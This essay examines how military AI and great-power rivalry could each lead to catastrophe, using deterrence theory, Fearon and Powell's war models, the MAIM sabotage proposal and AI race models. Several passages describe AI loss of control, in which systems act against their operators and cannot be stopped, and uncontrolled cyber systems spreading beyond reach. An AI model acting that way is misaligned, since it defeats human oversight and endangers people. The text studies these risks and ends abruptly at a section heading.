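# AI and great-power war as linked routes to catastrophe, and the role of a single leader's decision

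## The two dangers and the ways they connect

In a great-power war, states with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them fight one another directly. The main great powers in 2026 are the United States, China and Russia, all of which have nuclear weapons. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer danger. Armed forces already use it to sort intelligence and recommend actions, and some researchers fear that more capable systems could escape human control entirely. Specialists mostly study the two dangers separately, but AI could help start a war, and a war could push governments to use AI recklessly. In both cases, a single leader may be able to take the decisive step.

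### Catastrophe, military AI and loss of control

Researchers have not agreed on how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, set the threshold at one million deaths, across several regions of the world and within minutes to several years. They cite an older proposal by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss would clearly qualify. A high threshold is more useful for comparing nuclear war with AI, so here a catastrophe means an event that kills many millions of people or breaks down the global order. An existential catastrophe also destroys humanity's long-term prospects, for example through extinction. A nuclear war that killed two hundred million people would be a catastrophe by any of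 these standards, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never rebuild.

AI is also a loose term. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses it for any computational technique that lets machines solve problems that once only human thought could solve, such as interpreting images or producing language. Military AI is any of these techniques that armed forces use, and much of it does routine work in logistics, maintenance and training. Most public debate is about autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. Maas and colleagues nevertheless judged these weapons unlikely to kill a million people by themselves in the near term. They saw significantly more potential for catastrophe in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons.

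One such connection is the decision-support system, software that sorts information and proposes options while a person makes the decision. A commander might use one to locate an enemy fleet, forecast its position tomorrow, or get a recommended response. Many officials answer worries about such software with the rule that a "human in the loop" must make or approve a decision before a machine carries it out. But that person may simply accept what the software proposes. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. Checking the output is hardest when time is short or when nobody can see how the system reached its answer.

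In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. This differs from a decision-support system misreading a radar image, because operators can still turn that system off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three conditions that would all have to be met for this loss of control to happen: AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.

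### Deterrence and escalation

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat that whoever attacks with nuclear weapons will suffer a nuclear attack in return. The threat works only if enough of the victim's weapons would survive the first blow to strike back, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks that keep moving provide it. When both sides have it, neither gains by striking first, even in a bad crisis. But if one side's leaders doubt, even mistakenly, that their weapons would survive, they may feel that they must fire before they lose the chance. Russia and the United States also keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes on warning of an attack, before any warhead has landed, which leaves very little time to find out whether a warning is real.

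A conventional war can turn nuclear in several ways. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), 2025) makes the usual distinctions between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a state's leaders intend it, for example when their army is collapsing and they use a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's advance. It is inadvertent when one side's deliberate act crosses a line it did not know the other side had. A state might hack a satellite to hamper the enemy's ordinary forces without realising that the enemy's nuclear forces also depend on it. The enemy's leaders then respond as if someone had attacked their deterrent. Accidental escalation comes from mistaken or unauthorised actions, such as a launch in response to a false alarm. The Soviet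 officer Stanislav Petrov faced that possibility in 1983 and chose not to report an alarm that turned out to be false.

### How each danger can feed the other

AI could cause a war by failing. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which leaders order nuclear use or prevent it. Suppose software in such a system combines radar and satellite data and reports missiles that do not exist. The duty officers have seen it work correctly many times, so they pass the warning up, and a president with a few minutes to decide orders a launch.

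AI could also cause a war by working well, or by seeming to. A missile that relies on being hidden no longer deters an enemy who can find it. Some Chinese military researchers now doubt that their country's arsenal would survive an American strike guided by AI, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), a French-language account of a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 100 recent Chinese studies. The investigation documents this fear but includes no proof that AI can already locate China's mobile or concealed missiles, and no official statement from Beijing. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect key parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear states to remain survivable in the near term, and see more danger for small arsenals such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea.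 Still, leaders who fear for their arsenal might fire early in a crisis. In calmer times, leaders who saw a rival pulling ahead in AI might consider preventive war, which means starting a war now for fear of being weaker later.

War, or mere rivalry, can also lead to an AI catastrophe. A government at war might hear from its spies that the enemy is about to hand its cyber operations to an autonomous system, and rush its own system into service after a week of testing instead of the year it needed. That system could then spread to networks its operators cannot reach and keep attacking after the ceasefire. No such case is known, but Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that competition between states already risks putting military decision-support systems into use before anyone has tested them enough.

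Sometimes neither danger causes the other, but both have the same cause. In a standoff over Taiwan, Washington and Beijing might raise the alert level of their nuclear forces and, in the same week, lift restrictions on military AI and break off talks about its safety. The standoff would be a shared cause, a condition or event that makes two catastrophes more likely at once, so their probabilities are not independent. A related idea is the risk factor, a condition such as great-power rivalry that raises the probability of several catastrophes without itself being one. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes how this rivalry can reinforce itself, as the great powers protect their security in ways that deepen the general sense of insecurity.

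A single leader's decision could also lead to either catastrophe. A president with sole authority, meaning the power to order nuclear use without anyone else's consent, could start a nuclear war. The leader of a government or a company might also overrule worried engineers and deploy a dangerous AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows that loss of control could result from people deliberately releasing highly agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals with little supervision. Other factors usually shape such decisions. For example, rivalry may have rushed AI software into service, that software may have produced the warning of an attack, and the leader may have had six minutes to read it.

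### Why separate lists miscount

Inventories of global risk tend to list each danger separately, so a chain of events that links two dangers has no obvious place in them. If a faulty AI warning started a nuclear war, a nuclear analyst could count the war because nuclear weapons caused the deaths, and an AI analyst could count it because an AI error set it off. Anyone who added up the two lists would then count the same war twice.

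The same war can also be left out of both risk estimates. An analyst who estimates the chance of nuclear war from the Cold War record has no data on modern AI failures. A colleague who studies loss of control may exclude the case because people gave the order and the software never escaped human control.

Suppose, for illustration, that the true chance of nuclear war over some period is 10 per cent and the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is 5 per cent. Each figure includes the same 2 percentage points for a nuclear war that begins with an AI error. If the two dangers do not overlap in any other way, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 13 per cent. Adding the two figures gives 15 per cent because the shared cases are counted twice. If the analysts of both dangers leave those cases out, their estimates are 8 and 3 per cent, which add up to only 11. The shared cases are part of the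 compound risk, which is the risk from two or more dangers taken together, including the ways they cause or worsen each other.

Published work could lead to both errors. Garcia's subject, AI in military decision-making, has its own numbered entry in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, yet the gravest danger she describes is nuclear and arises from AI in command and control. A reader who wanted to add her entry to one for nuclear war would first have to work out how much they overlap. Maas and colleagues found in 2023 that, with few exceptions, research on catastrophic AI risk dealt with future non-military systems and paid little attention to military uses. Risk factors are even easier to leave out of a list of risks. Rivalry, for example, kills nobody by itself, so it may get no entry, even where reducing it would lower several of the other figures.

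### The nuclear setting in late 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Many nuclear command-and-control systems now use AI. The details are secret, but Kristensen and Korda report a working assumption that AI mainly does supporting jobs such as predictive maintenance and training, and has little part in launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis.

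New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Its end left the world's two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). The expiry also stopped the official declarations that outsiders had used to learn how many weapons each side deployed.

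China never accepted such limits, and its arsenal is growing faster than any other. The Pentagon estimates that China had warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and the low 600s through 2024, and expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Tang (2026), in *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, reports that President Donald Trump said on 20 November, "They'll catch us within 10 years." *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, published by El Cronista, puts the US stockpile at roughly 3,700 warheads and Russia's at 4,400. To catch up within a decade, China would have to expand its arsenal much faster than it did last year, since Kristensen and Korda put it at about 620 warheads in January 2026, only some 20 more than a year earlier. Even the Pentagon's projection would require China to add roughly 75 to 95 warheads a year.

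The purpose of China's nuclear build-up remains in dispute. Many in Washington think China is racing toward nuclear parity. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, concludes from Chinese sources that since the 1960s the size and shape of the force have followed the leadership's judgement of who the main adversary is. Chernavskikh and Palayer think one motive is probably worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous. If they are right, military AI is already affecting the nuclear balance without having any part in launch orders.

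Diplomacy has produced little so far. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

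### Evidence without a direct experiment

Nobody can test these connections directly, because that would require comparing many similar worlds, some with military AI and some without, and letting their crises run, even to nuclear war. There are no AI-era nuclear wars to study, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Catastrophic loss of control over AI has no past cases either, and experts disagree about how likely it is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the research, finds such scenarios only weakly plausible on present evidence but still recommends watching for the AI abilities that would make them possible.

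Researchers therefore work with indirect evidence. Laws and official documents establish who may give an order, but they are a poor guide to what that person would do in a crisis. Historians can study how real leaders acted under real fear in past crises, though the cases are few and nearly all older than modern AI. Experiments with volunteers can isolate a single cause, such as whether advice comes from a machine or a colleague, but the volunteers know that nobody will die. Researchers can run a language model through a simulated crisis thousands of times and learn a good deal about the model, but less about a government that consults one. The fighting in Ukraine and Iran provides evidence from actual combat, though no two great powers are fighting each other directly in these wars. Probability models and expert forecasts are the only way to combine all this into a number, and the number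 depends heavily on assumptions that no one has been able to check.

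## Arguments that AI could start or widen a great-power war

AI could contribute in two ways to a war that kills many millions of people. Armed forces could kill them with AI-guided weapons, or AI could make leaders more likely to use the nuclear weapons they already have. The second is the more plausible route to a global catastrophe.

### Drone swarms compared with nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues asked what it would take for a swarm of small armed drones to kill a million people. The physicist Anthony Aguirre had estimated that such a drone might cost $100. If half the drones hit their targets and delivery doubles the price, a million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million, which a large state could easily afford. Supply looked like the harder problem, because in 2019 the defence publisher Janes expected buyers worldwide to acquire only about 2,000 attack drones over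 the next decade. Consumers bought some five million drones in 2020, but very small drones cannot fly far or carry much.

Those supply figures are now badly out of date, because the war in Ukraine has turned cheap attack drones into a mass-produced weapon. The comparison with nuclear weapons holds up better. An attacker would have to get millions of drones past any defences and within range of their victims, while about 2,000 nuclear warheads are already on missiles at high alert. An American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that 100 nuclear explosions over cities and industrial areas could put two billion people at risk of starvation, because smoke would cool the climate and ruin harvests. Some scientists dispute the climate models behind such figures. Drones carrying biological or chemical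 agents might be deadlier than those in Aguirre's estimate, a possibility Maas and colleagues leave open.

AI could lead to nuclear war by changing a single decision. Maas and colleagues outline six ways this could happen: AI could take part in launch decisions, speed up a conflict, fail in systems around the arsenal such as power grids, spread false information, help hackers attack nuclear command, or weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The scenarios are hypothetical and have no probabilities attached, so they show how AI could lead to nuclear war but not how likely that is.

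### Less time to decide

If an army uses AI to find targets and plan strikes in minutes instead of hours, its enemy may expect less warning and shorten its own procedures, with fewer officers checking each report and more software filtering them. When an alarm comes, the enemy's leader would see a recommendation instead of the raw evidence and have no time to question it. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI point out that systems with no nuclear role can create this pressure, because they set the pace of the conventional war in which leaders make nuclear decisions. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have even less time, since missiles can cross the border in minutes. A general who believes that the enemy can decide faster may rush even if the enemy's software does not work.

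The same speed could also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes thirty minutes to arrive and officers need ten to interpret the radar data, software that does it in two gives the president eight more minutes to think. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mostly treats AI competition as dangerous, but acknowledges that AI might also be less prone than people to the emotions and mental limits that distort judgement in a crisis. The argument about extra time is strongest for long-range missiles, whose flight time does not depend on AI. It is much weaker for cyberattacks and drone battles, where both sides can use AI to attack faster, which uses up the time that better analysis saves.

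A government that feared it would have no time to decide could let a machine order a nuclear launch. Few governments seem to want this. According to Chernavskikh and Palayer, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have said they intend to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Maas and colleagues found little serious interest in automating launch orders. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would hold to such a pledge. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a largely automatic system for retaliating if the leadership was destroyed, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Even if no leader ever delegates the final order, rushed decisions would still be a danger.

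### Fear for the second strike

Cheap autonomous naval drones might become able to follow missile submarines, and image-recognition software might find mobile launchers in satellite pictures. The country that owns the submarines and launchers would then have a reason to fire its missiles early, and its rival might also become convinced that a first strike would succeed.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple formula for the attacker's choice. Let V be the attacker's gain from a successful first strike, D the damage it would suffer from retaliation, and π the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can be used. Leaving aside the cost of the strike itself, attacking pays only if

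π·V > (1 − π)·D.

If D is 100 and the strike has an even chance of success, V must be more than 100 to justify it. At 90 per cent, V need only exceed about 11, and at 99 per cent about 1. Better tracking can therefore make an attack tempting for a much smaller gain, but only when it finds nearly everything. The formula also treats success as all or nothing, but a single surviving submarine could still destroy several cities.

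The temptation to strike first can make peace hard to keep even when both sides would prefer it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), by the political scientist Robert Powell, shows that a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, so waiting shifts power to the rival. In his model, if war would destroy a tenth of what the two states are fighting over, peace breaks down once striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of victory by more than about 11 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no first-strike advantage is large enough to break the peace. For nuclear states, striking first again makes sense only if retaliation would be small.

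In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon, another political scientist, doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first in July 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks such advantages mainly narrow the range of deals that both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

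There are also practical reasons to doubt that AI will make arsenals easy to find. Submarines can change their routes, and armies can deploy decoys or move their launchers more often. Maas and colleagues report an argument that militaries have too few reliable images of mobile launchers to train good recognition software. In a 2025 essay that Rendall and colleagues cite, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such tracking even if the attacker had superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. These are good reasons, but a government that believes in the capability may still be afraid. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. For example, a drone that a navy sends only to watch a submarine base could look like preparation for an attack.

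### Attacks on shared sensors

Conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and conventional missile attacks and can trigger missile defences. Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads, and the United States also uses nuclear-capable bombers to attack ships.

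In a war over Taiwan, an AI-assisted attack on American early-warning satellites could lead to inadvertent escalation. Chinese commanders might use AI to find a weakness in the satellites' software and disable several of them, so that American defences could not intercept China's conventional missiles. Officials in Washington would then be unable to detect a nuclear launch from part of the Pacific. Because they could not tell whether China was trying to win the conventional war or preparing a nuclear strike, they might disperse their bombers and raise the alert level. China might detect those preparations and fear that the United States was preparing a nuclear strike.

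Most of this danger existed before AI, because it comes from the shared equipment. AI adds to it by making attacks on such equipment easier, or by making leaders on either side believe such attacks will work. AI could also reduce the danger by helping defenders find and repair weaknesses first, and by giving commanders better intelligence about which satellites to leave alone. Maas and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI will strengthen cyber defence as much as attack. Moving nuclear warning onto separate satellites would reduce the danger whether AI favours attack or defence.

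### Autonomous systems that react to each other

Fighting could also begin before any leader chooses it. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats programmed to treat a fast approach as hostile, and jamming has cut the boats' links to their operators. One boat speeds up to keep a rival boat in view. The rival turns towards it, and the first boat fires. Other boats join in, and a crewed ship is already sinking when either government learns of the clash.

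Armed forces want autonomy partly for conditions like these, because uncrewed systems without a radio link must either act alone or stop working. Alliances could then widen the war. If the sinking ship belonged to an American ally, the United States would have to decide whether to defend that ally in a fight nobody had planned.

No known war has started this way, and the evidence from simpler machines is fairly reassuring. Maas and colleagues note that dozens of countries have for years used ship-mounted guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. But these guns defend one ship against a fast-moving object, which is much easier than judging a rival's intentions in a crowded strait. Accidents with early autonomous weapons may also make armed forces slower to adopt more ambitious ones. When only machines are lost, leaders can stop fighting more easily, because a government that wants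 peace can call the first shot a malfunction. Stopping would be harder if the clash had damaged something vital, such as a submarine carrying nuclear missiles.

### False information that reaches a leader

A false alarm can come from a software error or from deliberate deception. Suppose a third country wants two great powers to fight. It fabricates a recording of one power's general ordering missile crews to prepare, and plants matching entries in a hacked logistics database. The other power's intelligence software finds that the two items agree and raises its estimate of the threat. Analysts who do not know that both came from the same forger treat them as independent confirmation. Their president puts forces on alert, and the accused country responds with its own alert, which is real evidence of preparations for war.

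Researchers use the term catalytic escalation for cases where a third party sets off a war between two others. Machine learning makes this easier in some respects, because attackers can manipulate the data that AI systems rely on. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that AI may also misidentify threats without any attacker, by producing information that is not in its data. Rendall and colleagues add that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

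AI could also prevent some of these mistakes. Software that compares radar, satellite and seismic data might show that a reported attack came from a single faulty sensor. AI could expose forged recordings or help inspectors monitor arms-control agreements. It might also give governments a more accurate picture of each other's strength and so prevent wars that begin because both sides expect to win.

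Fearon's example of such a misjudgement is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Before the war, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance if it attacked at once. Russia might have compromised if its leaders had known how strong Japan was. But they had no reason to believe what Japan said about its own army, and Japan would have weakened its attack by revealing the plan. AI would not remove this incentive to hide one's strengths.

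AI is also hard to observe from outside. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that analysts cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles. Two governments could therefore have excellent intelligence about each other's armies and still disagree about who would win a war.

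### A rival's expected lead as a motive for war

Better information would not remove every reason to fight. Fearon's article explains how a commitment problem could lead two states to war even if they agreed exactly about each other's strength and intentions. The weaker but rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future power, but no higher authority can enforce that promise. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it is still strong.

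A simplified two-period model, based on Fearon's and Powell's work, shows when this happens. In each period the two states divide a prize worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize in every remaining period. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability *p1* and in the second with a lower probability *p2*. War costs the declining state *a* and its rival *b*.

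If the declining state fights now, it wins both prizes with probability p1 and suffers war losses of a, so its expected payoff is 2·p1 − a.

If it waits, the rival can offer it at most the whole of the first prize, which is worth 1. In the second period the rival could expect 1 − p2 − b from a war, so nobody would believe a promise that left it with less than that. The most it can credibly leave to the declining state is the rest of the second prize, p2 + b. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p2 + b, and the declining state fights now if

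2·p1 − a > 1 + p2 + b.

Suppose that the declining state has a 90 per cent chance of winning today and that war costs each side 0.1. If its chance will fall to 30 per cent, fighting now is worth 1.7 and waiting at most 1.4, so it attacks. If its chance will fall only to 70 per cent, waiting can be worth up to 1.8, so peace is possible. Peace also depends on how much the rising state concedes. In Fearon's version, the rising state leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, p2 − a. Waiting is then worth 1.6 in the second example, so the declining state attacks in that case too.

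Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army. Even if it never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but that the First World War also had other causes.

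For AI, p2 represents what a government expects once its rival has a large lead. Some writers fear that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way on any issue indefinitely. The LessWrong essay puts the chance of this at over 50 per cent if one country develops superintelligence alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more doubtful, because the leading country would also have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to an acceptable level. But they argue that a rival government might act on the fear alone. It might even misjudge who holds the power. Chinese military researchers treated the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, though a private company had built it.

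Doubt about whether a rival will gain such an advantage can prevent a war. In the example above, suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 10 per cent if its rival gains a decisive advantage and otherwise stay at 90 per cent. A leader who gives the rival a one-in-four chance of success expects p2 to be 0.7 on average, which allows peace, while a leader who gives it a three-in-four chance expects 0.3 and attacks. This is why Patell and Guest think modest reassurance could be enough. The United States would only have to persuade its rivals that the danger is too small to justify a war, not prove its good intentions beyond doubt.

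The two-period model has limits that matter for China and the United States. A state in that model attacks only if it would probably win today, because the rival can satisfy a weaker state by offering it the whole of the first period's prize. Over ten periods, a state with only a 50 per cent chance of winning might also attack. If that chance were about to fall permanently to 10 per cent, the state would attack unless the two sides' combined costs of war exceeded 3.1 times one period's prize.

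In the model, war also does damage only once, whereas nuclear war would do lasting damage. Powell addresses this by assuming that war permanently destroys part of the prize. If it destroys a fifth, very patient states fight when the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points, but if it destroys half, no decline is steep enough to make them fight. A full nuclear war between great powers would surely destroy more than half of the prize, so a rational leader would start a preventive war only if they believed it would stay limited or feared something worse than the model includes. Patell and Guest suggest that some governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid losing their independence.

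Secrecy could also make war more likely. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an article on the website Political Violence at a Glance, explains a result by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. If a rival could fully observe a state's new weapons programme, it could threaten to attack before the weapons were ready, and the state would not start the programme. War therefore requires some uncertainty about whether power is about to shift. Superintelligence projects fit that condition rather well, since outsiders can see the buildings but not the software.

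### Sabotage as deterrence

The best-known proposal for preventing a war over superintelligence relies on a similar threat to attack a project before it succeeds. It comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who are respectively an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state would have little reason to seek dominance through AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project first.

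Rivals would have reason to carry out the threat because the project's owner might come to dominate them if it succeeded, or might lose control of the AI and harm them along with everyone else. They could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its work. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to one another in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a larger war.

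The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a weakness. A state with a secure second strike can wait to see whether the enemy launches, but under MAIM a state must act before its rival succeeds, and it may not know how close the rival is. The title of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* refers to this difficulty. A government that waits for clear evidence may act too late, while one that acts on weak evidence may bomb a harmless research centre. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the proposal with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international ban on advanced AI development, which signatories would enforce by air strike if necessary. That plan also assumes that outsiders can detect dangerous progress in time and stop it.

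Other critics doubt that the arrangement would be stable. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that it does not lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Each state might still hope to win the race in secret, and the uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that confrontations over superintelligence could be more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, partly because the rules of engagement would be much less clear.

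Better defences for AI projects could make war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), accept that mutual deterrence could slow AI development on both sides. But if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. A state that wanted to stop its rival would then have to choose between accepting the rival's lead and openly attacking the territory of a nuclear power.

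Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They start from the claim that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If so, they argue, governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, so it is better to have clear rules for it. This is persuasive if leaders would attack, but researchers disagree widely about whether they would. In the studies that Patell and Guest compare, Hendrycks and colleagues consider preventive conflict very likely, while a group led by Burdette considers it unlikely.

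Patell and Guest prefer reducing the motive for an attack. In Fearon's model, a rising state can avoid war by giving up some of its new strength, as European states sometimes did by letting their rivals gain territory too. The United States could similarly try to limit what it could do with powerful AI. It could promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, write that promise into the rules its AI systems follow, or restrict which officials can use them. These measures would be hard to trust, because the gains from breaking the promise might be far larger than any penalty. Intentions can also change with a new government, so leaders in Beijing might believe that the current president would show restraint and still fear the next one.

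## Arguments that rivalry or war could cause an AI catastrophe

Rivalry or war could also cause a catastrophe without anyone using a nuclear weapon. A government that feared falling behind might deploy an AI system before its engineers knew how to control it.

### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams, such as companies or governments, to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

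A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so the cut gains it ε·s·e/μ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

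s = μ/(e·n),

or at complete safety if this figure is above 1.

With μ at 1, two bitterly hostile teams (enmity e = 1) choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and their enmity is only 0.5, both choose complete safety. War would increase enmity and so reduce safety, because a government at war has far more to fear from its rival's success.

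A close race is especially dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth s·(1 − e), so it has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. If e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.5 can choose a safety level of up to 0.5 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, but a leader ahead by 0.1 can choose only up to 0.1.

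Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two hostile teams with μ at 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. This is a difficulty for MAIM, the sabotage proposal, which depends on governments watching each other's progress. But the same monitoring could help governments check that a rival is keeping a promise to slow down. The model doesn't include such promises, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

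### When racing pays

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every precaution slows a team down. If careful testing also produced more useful systems, a team could be safer and faster. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. A government that underestimated the danger would probably take fewer precautions than their formulas predict.

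Other models differ in how they account for the catastrophe. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any country that pauses alone becomes less secure by this measure, but only because the formula leaves out the harm a disaster would do to both countries. The justification for this omission is that defeat by a rival seems immediate and a loss of control seems distant. That may describe how some leaders think, but it does not show that they are right to race.

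*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models an AI race as a game between two countries that share the danger of a catastrophe. If the outcome is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, so *W* is how much worse it is to lose than to win. A country that races has a safety level of 0.85. Suppose the countries are evenly matched and a catastrophe is worth 0. If both observe a moratorium, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. Breaking the moratorium would be worth only 0.85 even if it guaranteed victory, so it cannot be the better choice unless *W* is above 0.3. A country should therefore prefer the moratorium if it expects second place to be tolerable, but may not if it expects to be subjugated.

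Some people accept that AI is dangerous and conclude that the United States should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment and use the time for safety. The race model partly supports him, since a larger lead allows more safety. Rendall and colleagues object that China might start a preventive war before the United States could do this. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use the lead for safety. If China responded by speeding up, the United States might never gain the lead.

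Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculated how a common speed limit could affect three competing companies. The calculation covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. The calculation is more informative about the difference between all the companies slowing down and only one doing so. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only partly, and much of the danger remains.

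In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not restrict how fast they develop AI. Gan therefore expects each company to gain as much from speeding up as it did before the accord.

It is also unclear whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find little sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to get there first. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is hard to reconcile with a race. They worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

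### Pressure to deploy early

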